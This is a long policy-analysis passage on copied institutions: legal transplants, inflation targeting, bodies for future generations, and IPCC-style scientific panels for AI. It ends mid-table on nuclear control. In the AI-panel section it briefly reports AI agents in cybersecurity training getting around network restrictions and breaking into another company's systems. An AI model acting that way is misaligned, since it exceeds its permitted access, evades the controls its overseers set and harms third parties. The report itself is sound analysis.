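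Inflation targeting looked more effective in its first decade than it did later. Inflation fell in all eleven countries that adopted inflation targets by 1999, but in only about half of the later adopters. Many early adopters started with high inflation, whereas many later ones had already brought theirs down. This selection effect probably makes the early record of many widely copied institutions look too good, because governments tend to try something new when things are going badly.

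### How countries received their laws

Legal codes are an older case of large-scale copying. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, most countries took their formal law from England, France or Germany, directly or through another country. In the 1990s, economists found that countries with English common law gave investors the best protection on paper, and some concluded that poorer countries should copy it.

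Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, asked whether it mattered more how a country had received its law. They sorted 49 countries into three groups:

- Ten "origins", such as France and England, had developed their law mainly at home.
- Eleven "receptive transplants" had either adapted foreign law to local conditions or had a population that already knew its basic principles. Japan compared French and German models and left room for local custom in its final codes. Settlers in Australia brought English law with them.
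- Twenty-eight "unreceptive transplants" had done neither. Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. It dropped the rule that companies needed state approval, apparently without considering the effects, and brought the rule back decades later by copying Chile, when most other countries had abandoned it.

Berkowitz and colleagues measured how well each legal system worked by combining survey scores for the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that the state would seize property or break contracts. Unreceptive transplants scored about 3 points lower than origins, or 70 per cent of a standard deviation, after allowing for legal family and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. They call this gap the transplant effect. French law was associated with a smaller gap, 48 per cent of a standard deviation. Receptive transplants did about as well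 as origins.

In the model, each point on the legal score raises the natural logarithm of income per person by 0.329, so a gain of 3.017 points multiplies income by *e*^(0.329 × 3.017), or about 2.7. By this calculation, Colombia's income per person in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400 if it had received its law well.

That figure is right only if the way a country received its law caused the whole difference, which is doubtful. Australia, Canada and New Zealand count as receptive because British settlers took them over, but the settlers brought much more than law. Classifying the countries also required judgement. Berkowitz and colleagues reclassified several disputed countries and got similar results, but anyone who knows that Japan succeeded may more readily see careful adaptation in its history. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore count as unreceptive but later succeeded,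 so the effects of a bad start need not be permanent.

A government that plans to copy a law can adapt it, but can't choose whether its people already know it. The study's evidence for adaptation is weaker than its evidence for familiarity, because only four of the eleven receptive countries (Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan) qualified through adaptation alone. Adapting the law is still sensible advice, and the political scientist Richard Rose built a method of lesson-drawing around the same concern.

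### Whether law can be copied at all

Legal scholars have debated copying more generally. In *Legal Transplants* (1974), Alan Watson challenged the belief that a society's law grows out of that society and fits it closely. He argued mainly from history. Much of the private law of western Europe goes back to rules Roman jurists wrote for a slave-owning empire, and countries with very different economies and politics have since used them.

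Pierre Legrand (1997) argued in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* that nobody can transplant a law. In his view, a rule consists of both its words and the meaning a particular legal culture gives them. A country that adopts another's words ends up with a different rule, because its judges and citizens understand them in their own way. Berkowitz and colleagues give an example that fits this argument, although they do not share Legrand's conclusion. A ban on stealing seems clear, but people who hold land in common may disagree with private owners about whether it covers taking more than a fair share from a common pasture.

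Watson and Legrand disagreed less than it seems. Watson accepted that a rule changes when it moves to a new country. He was explaining where legal rules come from, and for that it is enough that lawmakers copy them. Legrand was interested in what the rules mean to the people who live under them.

Neither position settles whether a copied institution will have the same effect. Watson's history shows that copying is common, not that it works. In early twentieth-century China, for example, many firms took the label "limited liability company" from Western law but remained unincorporated family businesses. Legrand's argument doesn't show that copying fails, because a Japanese judge may understand a German rule differently from a German judge and still enforce contracts just as reliably.

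### Copies that keep only the form

Some countries copy the laws and offices of another country's institution, but the copy does little of what the original does. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews compare such copies to harmless snakes with the markings of venomous ones. Lenders and aid donors can easily check whether a country has passed a law or set up an agency, but it is much harder to check whether the agency does its job. A government can therefore win money and approval just by passing the law or setting up the agency, and has less reason to take the difficult steps that would make it work. Reformers can make matters worse by demanding more of a new agency than it can do. Its staff then keep up the appearance of reform while working as they did before.

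Imam and Poghosyan excluded Ghana, Guatemala, Moldova, Türkiye and Uganda from their sample. All five officially had inflation targets, but their inflation had exceeded 10 per cent even before the 2022 shock, which cast doubt on whether they were really using them. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how targeting works when a central bank practises it. But a government deciding whether to copy the design should count them, because its own attempt might turn out the same way.

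Türkiye is the best-known of them. A 2001 law made price stability the central bank's main goal and let the bank choose how to pursue it. The country formally adopted inflation targeting in 2006, and from 2012 its target was 5 per cent. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believed that high interest rates cause inflation, and he dismissed three governors in less than two years. He dismissed the third, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after the bank raised its rate to 19 per cent. Ağbal's successor cut the rate to 14 per cent by the end of the year while inflation was rising, and official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022.

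Throughout this period the bank had a target, published forecasts and met regularly to set interest rates. But no governor could raise rates against the president's wishes and stay in office, which is what independence was meant to allow in the original design. After his re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed new officials and let them raise the rate to 50 per cent. Inflation began to fall the following summer, while the official target remained 5 per cent.

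## National bodies for future generations as a guide to larger reforms

Governments made central banks independent because politicians facing election have reason to put the next year ahead of the next ten. Some philosophers and campaigners apply the same reasoning to government as a whole. People who will be born in a century can't vote, lobby or sue, so these reformers want institutions that protect future people's interests now. A few countries have tried this on a small scale since the 1990s, and advocates of much larger reforms use the results as precedents.

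### Four proposals

The philosophers John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, trace political short-termism to three kinds of cause. Politicians may know too little about the future, they may care too little about people they will never meet, and their institutions may punish them for acting on what they know and care about. A policy that costs money before the next election and pays off after it is a typical example. They propose four remedies:

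- **Research institutes** inside government would report on long-term trends and on the likely effects of policies. They would choose their own topics, and parliament might have to read their reports and reply.
- **Posterity impact statements** would accompany any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. Embarrassment might be enough to deter harmful bills, or the law could make legislators pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage.
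- **Futures assemblies** of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot, would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years on a high salary, with no election to win and no donors to please.
- **A legislative house for future generations** would have to approve every law. Its members would also come from a lottery, and their pensions would depend on how things turned out decades later.

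In one version of the pension scheme, members of the house several decades from now would set the pensions of today's members. They would know that their own successors would judge them in turn, partly on how they had used this power, so in theory the incentive could extend over many generations.

John and MacAskill think governments could adopt the institutes, statements and assemblies straight away, and that the evidence for them is strong. They call the legislative house speculative, and say it would need a culture more focused on the long term than that of any modern country.

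### Israel and Hungary

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under Shlomo Shoham, a judge and former legal adviser to a Knesset committee. According to the campaign group World Future Council (2016), the commission's remit included the environment, natural resources and science, and it could initiate bills. It could also demand information from public bodies and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill. Near the end of a parliamentary session or just before a budget deadline, a delay can stop a bill from passing. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)*, an online directory entry, cites the World Future Council's view that the commission had an informal veto over legislation.

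Shoham's term ended in 2006, and the Knesset did not appoint a successor. The researcher N. Teschner, whom the think tank FDSD quotes, attributes this to the commission's cost and to legislators' feeling that it had "too much authority to interfere in their work". One legislator complained that the commission had not separated facts from moral judgements. Its effect on legislation is hard to measure, because a body that can threaten delay often gets its way in negotiations that leave no trace in the final law.

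Hungary's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2007, after a non-profit group campaigned for one with strong support from the country's president. The commissioner had to be elected by two-thirds of parliament, and according to OECD slides on the office, three votes failed before members agreed on Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer. By the end of 2008 he had about 40 staff, according to Converge, a sustainability research project. He could investigate complaints, comment on bills and challenge official decisions in court. Tóth Ambrusné (2010), in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, called these powers strong and very specific.

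In January 2012 a new law merged Hungary's separate ombudsman offices, and the commissioner for future generations became a deputy to the general ombudsman. The deputy can still investigate and advise, but must persuade the general ombudsman to challenge a law in the Constitutional Court. The office (AJBH) maintains in its own account, *The Role of the Ombudsman*, that its main approach has not changed. Krajnyák (2023) also finds in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* that the deputy still influences environmental protection. Hungary therefore weakened the role but did not abolish it, although John and MacAskill give its dates as 2008 to 2012.

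### Finland and Wales

Finland's parliament set up a temporary Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are all MPs, so it costs little beyond a small staff and the studies it commissions. Once in each parliamentary term the government publishes a report on a long-term question, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It seldom handles bills and can't block them. It has given every government a regular occasion to think about the long term, but it is hard to identify laws it has changed.

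Wales went further in 2015 with the Well-being of Future Generations Act. The Act requires ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies to pursue seven goals, including a healthier and a more equal Wales, and to follow five ways of working, including preventing problems. A commissioner advises them. The commissioner's strongest power is to review a public body, which must provide evidence and reply to the recommendations but does not have to carry them out. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, used this power twice. Her successor, Derek Walker, announced a review of energy policy in July 2026, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026).

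Official reviews of the Act are lukewarm. Audit Wales, the public auditor, concluded in April 2025 that the Act had changed conversations and influenced planning but was not driving change across the whole system. The Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, held an inquiry and agreed. Its report, *Fit for the Future?* (2026), describes good practice in some areas, low public awareness, and rhetoric that too often went beyond what citizens saw in daily life. A Welsh think tank warned the committee about "future-generations washing", in which public bodies use the Act's language while undermining it. Copied institutions that keep only the form of the original pose the same danger.

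Most witnesses thought the commissioner was good value. The office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, or roughly £53 for every £1 million the sector spends. But the Auditor General said assessing the Act's value for money would be difficult, if not impossible. Several witnesses, including Howe, noted that it is hard to prove the Act caused any particular decision.

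A cancelled motorway near Newport illustrates the difficulty. According to the news site Nation.Cymru, Howe had argued at a public inquiry that the road would make nonsense of the government's sustainability policies. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019 because of its cost and its environmental impact, and either reason might have been enough without the Act.

The road was under discussion again by October 2026. The Liberal Democrat councillor Black (2026) writes in *A U-turn too far* that Drakeford's own party now supports an amended version of it. The new Plaid Cymru government has ruled out the old route but ordered an 18-month study of other road improvements. Price (2026) reports in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* that Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards". An adviser who helps to win a decision like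 this may have to argue for it again under the next government.

### Whether power leads to abolition

John and MacAskill infer from Israel and Hungary that bodies with a veto or similar powers are currently "too partisan to survive an election cycle", so they recommend starting with weaker ones. Two academics cited Israel to the Senedd committee to make the same point. The committee decided against much stronger enforcement, but recommended that the Welsh government consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges.

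The dates fit this explanation badly. Israel's commission survived the 2003 election. In Hungary, the party that won a two-thirds majority in 2010 rewrote the whole constitution and reorganised all the ombudsmen, not just the one for future generations. The new constitution even mentions future generations. Hungary's commissioner may have lost independence because the government wanted fewer independent offices of any kind.

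Governments have closed weak bodies too. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could only give advice and cost only about $22 million a year. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, after Republicans had won control with a promise to cut spending. The British government closed its Sustainable Development Commission, an adviser and watchdog, in 2011, also to save money.

| Body | Main powers | What happened |
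|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | Could hold up bills and demand information | Ended in 2006 |
| Hungary's commissioner | Could investigate and go to court | Became a deputy in 2012 |
| Finland's committee | Advises | Continues |
| Wales's commissioner | Advises and reviews | Continues |
| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Advises | Continues |
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Advised | Closed in 1995 |
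| UK Sustainable Development Commission | Advised and monitored | Closed in 2011 |

If power made no difference, and two of the first four bodies in the table had to close or lose their independence, the chance that they would be the two powerful ones is 2/4 × 1/3, or one in six. Among all seven bodies, four of which closed or lost their independence, the chance that both powerful ones would be in that four is 4/7 × 3/6, or about 29 per cent. So the pattern could easily be an accident, even before allowing for the fact that whoever draws up such a list already knows what happened.

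Teschner's account of the Knesset is better evidence than the count because it includes the members' own reasons. They resented having given an outsider a way to obstruct their work. This is a warning for any body that needs legislators' continued support to keep its power over them.

### What advisory bodies can show

Research institutes have the closest precedents. The OTA produced 750 studies, and in a 1990 survey 91 per cent of congressional staff called its reports useful or very useful. John and MacAskill also cite an estimate that its work on synthetic fuels helped to save about 60 billion dollars. In the mid-1980s Congress did abandon its programme to make fuel from coal and shale, but oil prices had been falling for several years, which would have made the programme hard to defend anyway. The OTA's record is good evidence that legislators will use a research office if they have one,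 but much weaker evidence that the research makes them care about distant effects, since Congress would have spent any money the fuel studies saved within a few years.

According to John and MacAskill, Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures has made the government more receptive to unlikely but disastrous risks. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, so its ministers can expect to be in office when today's long-term problems arrive. This continuity helps the Centre work, and most democracies lack it. Wales has a foresight requirement that does not depend on one party staying in power. *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, explains that ministers must publish a report on future trends within a year of each election. The commissioner has also called for the Senedd to have its own Committee for the Future.

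Better information only helps if the forecasts are sound. *Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a critique of the proposals, gives the example of twentieth-century fears about overpopulation. People who were vaguely optimistic about food supplies turned out to be right, but experts wrongly expected resources to run out, and their ideas inspired forced sterilisation in India and China. A research institute with official standing could have made that mistake more influential.

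No government had tried a futures assembly when John and MacAskill wrote, so they rely on temporary citizens' assemblies. Ireland's 2016 assembly had about 100 members. Its advice led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and it also influenced the country's climate plan. But its recommendations on fixed-term parliaments and on how to run referendums had little effect. The members and the method were the same each time, but the government and the public already wanted a decision on some topics more than on others. A permanent assembly that chose its own topics would more often raise questions that they were not ready to decide.

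We can learn least from these precedents about the legislative house. Advisers in Finland and Wales have survived partly because governments can ignore their advice, whereas the house could stop any law. Israel's commission is a closer precedent, but the Knesset created it by ordinary law and could let it lapse. John and MacAskill's house would have constitutional protection, making it harder to abolish but also much harder to create.

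Existing second chambers are a more natural comparison. Britain's unelected House of Lords could once veto bills. In 1909 it rejected the government's budget, and within two years the elected House of Commons had taken away its power to block taxes and left it able only to delay most other bills. The episode suggests that an unelected house would be most at risk of losing its powers when it vetoed something voters cared about, although a chamber chosen by lot might command more respect than the Lords, who were defending landowners.

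### Impact statements

Posterity impact statements have a precedent in environmental impact statements, which the United States introduced in a 1969 law. Most countries have since adopted similar requirements. Before approving a dam or a motorway, for example, a US federal agency must publish the project's likely environmental effects and compare the alternatives.

John and MacAskill write that anyone who fails to produce an accurate assessment, or to carry out the promised plan for limiting the damage, can be legally liable. American federal law is weaker. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the 1969 law prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, and that an agency doesn't have to reduce the harm it predicts. Opponents can sue over a poor statement, and a court can order the agency to do more work. The resulting delay gives the law much of its force.

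The delays this system causes are easier to measure than its benefits. A White House review found that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. Agencies win most of the lawsuits, but even an unsuccessful one can hold up a project for years. Agencies also often improve a project while they write the statement, or drop a bad idea before anyone outside hears of it, but no count of finished statements includes those cases.

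Forecasts in environmental impact statements have been mediocre. In 1991 the ecologist Ralf Buckley checked the testable predictions in Australian statements against later measurements and found an average accuracy of 44 per cent. Most of these predictions concerned physical effects over a few years. The effects of a pension reform or a school curriculum over a century would be far harder to predict, and nobody could check the forecast in time to correct the policy.

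The American law is an unusually close precedent because it also covers legislation. Agencies are supposed to attach a statement when they propose a bill with significant environmental effects, but they rarely do. Members of Congress can introduce bills without one. In 1993 a federal appeals court refused to require a statement for the North American Free Trade Agreement, because the president would submit the agreement to Congress and the law does not bind the president. A legislature that wanted posterity statements would therefore have to apply the requirement to itself, and it could later repeal it.

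John Bird, a member of the House of Lords, proposed a bill that would have made British public bodies assess how a change in policy would affect people living at least 25 years later, or explain why they had not. It did not become law. Bird also uses the British welfare state as a precedent. According to Cargill and John's (2021) summary of his chapter in *The Long View*, he argues that the welfare state failed because it lacked long-term planning, and that governments would do better if laws had to pass a thorough test of their future effects.

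The history fits that argument only in part. William Beveridge's 1942 report, the basis for the welfare state, forecast that a national health service would cost £170 million a year in 1945 and the same in 1965, on the theory that better care would leave fewer people ill. The service cost far more than that almost as soon as it opened in 1948. Its founders had thought about the long term and got it wrong, so a compulsory statement might have repeated Beveridge's figure. A rule that made governments revisit their forecasts every few years would have helped more.

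### Capture by present interests

In 2020 the physicist Jess Riedel criticised the proposals using public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests as other people do. Future people can't reward or punish anyone the way companies, unions and campaign groups can. Riedel asked what would stop such groups from capturing the research institutes, and why universities with public grants could not do the same work. He also asked what would make members of a citizens' assembly serve future generations, other than being told to. He expected people to use posterity statements to block projects they disliked for short-term reasons, as they already do with environmental statements.

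Tyler John replied that governments have plenty of expertise but don't know whom to trust, so they need a small number of non-partisan bodies with good access to officials. Professional associations or a lottery could choose the researchers, and frequent changes of staff would make capture harder. This is a reasonable answer to capture by politicians but a less convincing one to capture by other interests, since professional associations have their own, and researchers who leave after a few years may be thinking about their next employer. The OTA had a different safeguard, a governing board split equally between the two parties and the two houses of Congress, which helped protect it from partisan control but didn't prevent its closure.

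John conceded that the assembly design has no strong mechanism for making members care more about future people. It relies on most people already caring somewhat, and it removes the elections, donors and party loyalties that get in the way. A method tried in the Japanese town of Yahaba in 2015 may do better. The town asked some residents to discuss its future as if they were living in 2060, and they gave more priority to long-term projects than residents who spoke for themselves. But they were advising on only one town, and no industry stood to lose billions from their advice.

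John found the objection to posterity statements the hardest to answer. He suggested that an independent institute could write them instead of politicians, but he remained quite uncertain how to prevent obstruction. The environmental precedent supports Riedel. Allowing opponents to challenge a statement in court gives them a way to delay, whatever their motives, but without that right a government can publish a superficial statement and carry on. Israel's commission faced a similar trade-off, because its power to hold up bills gave it influence but also made it enemies.

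The same objection applies to the pensions in the legislative house. The people who set them decades later would judge by their own interests. For instance, they might reward predecessors who had left them money rather than those who had protected people born another century later.

### The UN declaration

In September 2024 the members of the United Nations also adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. Governments promised to take future people into account in their decisions, but the declaration is not legally binding. It only took note of Secretary-General António Guterres's proposal for a special envoy to promote the cause. By mid-2025 he had not appointed anyone, and the UN was cutting jobs because several members had not paid their contributions.

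Wales helped make such ideas respectable. Jane Davidson, a former Welsh minister and one of the Act's original proponents, told the Senedd committee that the UK Foreign Office credited it with giving Wales "the biggest soft power" it had ever had. Yet in 2025 the Welsh government was still working out how to evaluate the Act, so other countries were taking an interest before anyone had measured its effects.

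Like the Welsh commissioner, a UN envoy would have to rely on persuasion, but from a weaker position. Welsh public bodies have a legal duty to consider future generations, and they must respond to the recommendations the commissioner makes after a review. Governments would have neither obligation under a UN envoy. The Welsh commissioner has achieved only mixed results even with these advantages, so an envoy without them would probably change less. UN members plan to review progress on the declaration in 2028.

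## The UN climate panel as a model for other scientific panels

In 2024, UN members adopted the Pact for the Future, with a declaration on future generations attached. The pact also promised a scientific panel on AI. Supporters of the panel often called for "an IPCC for AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. The *Global Governance Innovation Platform*, a project of the UN University's Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), counts close to a dozen proposals that imitate the IPCC.

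### How the climate panel works

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its members are governments, which meet in a plenary to decide what the reports will cover and to elect a bureau of scientists who run the work. An assessment then goes through four stages:

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the bureau chooses among them. The authors work unpaid.
2. The authors summarise the published research in a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
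3. The authors revise the draft, and experts and governments both comment on the new version.
4. Governments go through a short summary for policymakers line by line. All of them have to accept each sentence, but the authors can refuse wording that the full report does not support.

The review is unusually thorough. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments. It is also slow. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that a full cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. In 2014, for example, governments removed charts from a summary because the charts grouped countries' emissions by income, which might have affected negotiations over who should cut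 emissions. The charts stayed in the full report, which few politicians read.

### Agreed findings and changed policies

The IPCC's clearest achievement is getting governments with opposed interests to accept the same findings. In 1990 the panel thought it would take at least another decade to detect the human effect on temperatures with confidence. In 1995 governments accepted that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence", and in 2021 they accepted that this influence was unequivocal. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters agreed to both statements. Without the IPCC, scientists would still have reached these conclusions, but governments would have had no regular occasion to endorse them.

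The evidence that the panel has changed policy is much weaker, though people often credit it with that too. Oweke writes that climate and biodiversity show how a panel with the right balance of credibility and legitimacy can spur collective action. The panel's first assessment came out two years before the 1992 climate convention, but the same worry had led governments to create both the panel and the convention. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 per cent since 1990. They might have risen faster without the IPCC, but nobody has a good estimate of how much faster.

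After the IPCC's 2018 report on warming of 1.5°C, the British government asked its official advisers whether to tighten the national target, and in 2019 Parliament adopted a target of net zero emissions by 2050. However, Britain already had a climate law and falling emissions, and the report probably had the most influence on governments that were already inclined to act. Approving a finding also doesn't commit a later government. The United States had accepted the IPCC's findings, but in January 2026 it announced that it was leaving the panel.

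### The panels on biodiversity and pollution

The biodiversity panel, IPBES, which governments founded in 2012, is the closest copy of the climate panel. It kept the plenary, the volunteer authors and the line-by-line approval. Its founders also included the knowledge of Indigenous peoples and local communities, because much of what people know about species and ecosystems has never appeared in a journal. IPBES also produces reports on single subjects, such as pollinators. Oweke puts the panel's cycle at three years.

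In 2019 governments accepted a finding by the biodiversity panel IPBES that about a million species were at risk of extinction. Three years later they agreed to protect 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030. The 2019 assessment featured heavily in those talks, but governments had also set ambitious biodiversity targets in 2010, before IPBES existed, and had fully met none of them. So a new set of targets is weak evidence that the panel changed what governments do. The United States announced on the same day that it was leaving both IPBES and the IPCC.

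Governments decided in 2022 to create a similar panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, and completed the founding negotiations in June 2025. Like the climate panel, it has a plenary of governments. Unlike the climate panel, it will also do "horizon scanning", a search for hazards that regulators have not yet noticed, because companies bring new chemicals to market faster than anyone can assess them. Negotiators argued at length over experts with ties to industry. The panel would be a useful precedent for AI, since chemical companies, like AI companies, hold much of the evidence about their own products, but it is too new to have completed an assessment.

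### Two panels for AI

The International AI Safety Report began at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* explains that Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, with advice from a panel of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Like the IPCC, it summarises existing research. The country representatives helped shape its scope and commented on the full draft, but no sentence needed a government's approval. Bengio wrote in the interim version that the UK Government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. The interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between.

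The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI goes further in the same direction. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 experts serving three-year terms in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country or employer. They publish one report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when they see fit. The resolution keeps the IPCC's principle that reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It excludes military AI from the panel's scope and includes no step for governments to approve the reports.

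Oweke explains the changes. The annual cycle was meant to keep up with the technology. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more over the choice of experts, but richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenaries had written those rules.

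The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. They came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States voted against the appointments. The Inquirer reported that its delegate objected to the "nontransparent" selection and said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

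| | Role of governments | Cycle | Output by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Approve the summary line by line | 6–7 years | Six full assessments |
| IPBES | Approve the summary line by line | About 3 years | A global assessment and several on single subjects |
| Chemicals panel | Govern it through a plenary | Not yet clear | No completed assessment |
| International AI Safety Report | Advise and comment | About a year | Two full reports |
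| UN AI panel | Appoint the members | A year | A preliminary report and one brief |

Both AI bodies have therefore dropped line-by-line approval by governments, the step that produced the IPCC's best-established result. The American government can ignore the UN panel's findings without contradicting anything it has approved. This may matter less than it seems, because governments relied on the scientific assessments for the ozone treaty, which never had line-by-line approval either. But those assessments went to treaty members, who could tighten the treaty's limits. The UN panel instead presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days that ends in a summary by its chairs.

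### A faster subject

The preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued for six years, the length of an IPCC-style cycle, it would double 10 to 18 times, and the tasks would be more than a thousand times as long at the end of the cycle as at the beginning. By contrast, the world warms by roughly a quarter of a degree in a decade, so a climate report from six years ago is still mostly right.

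A yearly report reduces the problem but does not remove it, because at the same rates the tasks would still become three to eight times as long between reports. Thematic briefs are meant to fill the gap, and the first came quickly. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published its analysis, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September.

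This speed leaves less time for scrutiny. The panel wrote its preliminary report in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, notes that the brief came out as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Some of the IPCC's authority comes from the years its authors spend answering critics, so a panel that publishes within weeks has to earn trust in another way.

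Faster writing also can't help if the research does not exist yet. The preliminary report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may be too late to act by the time they have it. A panel can summarize studies sooner, but it has to wait for other people to produce the first good study of a new AI system's effects.

### Evidence that companies hold

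Climate scientists mostly work with evidence from public weather stations, satellites and ice cores. Exxon's scientists made accurate private forecasts of warming from the late 1970s, but the company could not stop others from measuring temperatures. AI companies have much more control over what outsiders can learn. According to the preliminary report, 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

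Neither AI panel's design solves this. Under the UN resolution, the panel is to synthesise existing research and has no power to demand records. Its brief on the Hugging Face break-in drew on what both companies had disclosed and on an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. That was a good deal of evidence, but the incident was already public and the victim was a second company. The panel would find it much harder to discover a dangerous test result that a developer kept to itself.

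Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticize the panel for warning about developers testing their own systems and then relying on benchmark scores and forecasts that come largely from developers or people close to them. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism doesn't come from an opponent of the idea. It is fair, although the panel had few other sources for the newest systems. The panel could at least mark which findings depend on a company's own claims.

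The designers did more about the related danger that companies might influence the experts. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Excluding them would have made the panel more independent and probably less well informed. During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested, as a compromise, letting up to three experts with industry ties join each working group.

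### Disagreement about what the risk is

Governments argue about who should pay to limit climate change, but they can measure warming in degrees. There is no similar measure for AI. Some experts worry most about losing control of powerful systems, and others about discrimination, lost jobs or the power of a few companies, so they can agree on the facts of an incident and still disagree about what kind of problem it was.

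In its brief on the Hugging Face incident, the UN's AI panel treated the incident mainly as evidence that training can give AI agents goals that conflict with human intentions, though it acknowledged that OpenAI had overlooked basic security. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) replied that a company had built an unsafe system and should be liable for the damage. The two readings are compatible, since a badly secured test can also reveal a dangerous tendency in the system. But the panel's reading gives priority to research on control, while the paper's gives priority to lawsuits.

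The climate panel has also had disputes over values. In 1995 some of its economists estimated the damage from warming by valuing a life in a poor country at as little as a fifteenth of a life in a rich one. Developing countries objected, and the summary that governments approved did not endorse the figures. Line-by-line approval made that disagreement public. The UN AI panel has no equivalent process. Its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but its preliminary report gives only a "broad consensus" that members need not endorse in every detail, so readers can't tell who disagreed or about what. The Oxford proposal would have let an advisory council add footnotes with dissenting opinions, which seems an easy improvement.

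Another option was to give different risks to different bodies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed that the UN cover AI broadly in reports that took several years, while a separate group of scientists assessed the risks of advanced systems every year. A similar division now exists, except that the UN panel also reports annually. Its preliminary report covers seven domains, from education to human rights, and the International AI Safety Report concentrates on the most capable systems. But Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the safety report for several of its central claims, including the evidence dilemma. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

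### Fit or convenience

Like scientific panels, other intergovernmental organisations tend to resemble each other. Political scientists have compared the designs of 534 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815, pairing each new one with those that already existed. They measured how far each pair overlapped in members, subject and tasks, such as monitoring or setting standards. The more a new organisation overlapped with an old one, the more alike their designs were, especially if the old one still existed. Shared tasks had the clearest link with similar design. Shared members mattered less, and the results for shared subjects were mixed.

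The researchers conclude that negotiators short of time and information look for a body that already does the job and borrow its structure. That is plausible, but good design would also produce a correlation between structure and tasks. Two organisations that inspect factories will both employ inspectors, even if neither copied the other. The preference for models that still exist is also ambiguous. Negotiators seem to treat survival as a sign of success, but the research on closures suggests that it may only be a sign of a large staff.

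Designers may choose the IPCC as a model out of convenience. UNU-CPR argues that leaders usually look for new institutions during a crisis, when they have little time, and so consider only the most visible models. The AI panels allow a closer look at this than the statistics do, because the record shows which parts of the IPCC model their designers reconsidered. They changed its long assessment cycle and its government approval, which people had complained about for years. They did much less about access to private evidence, which the IPCC had never needed and had no model for. Someone who started from that problem might have looked instead at air accident investigators, who in many countries can require an airline or a manufacturer to hand over its records.

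## Nuclear control as a model for governing AI

The UN's AI panel has no right to demand a company's records. People who want an international body with that power usually cite nuclear weapons as the precedent. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating AI, and a month later UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an agency inspired by it. But people who talk about nuclear control often run together three precedents with very different histories:

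| | Main idea | What happened |
|---|---|---|
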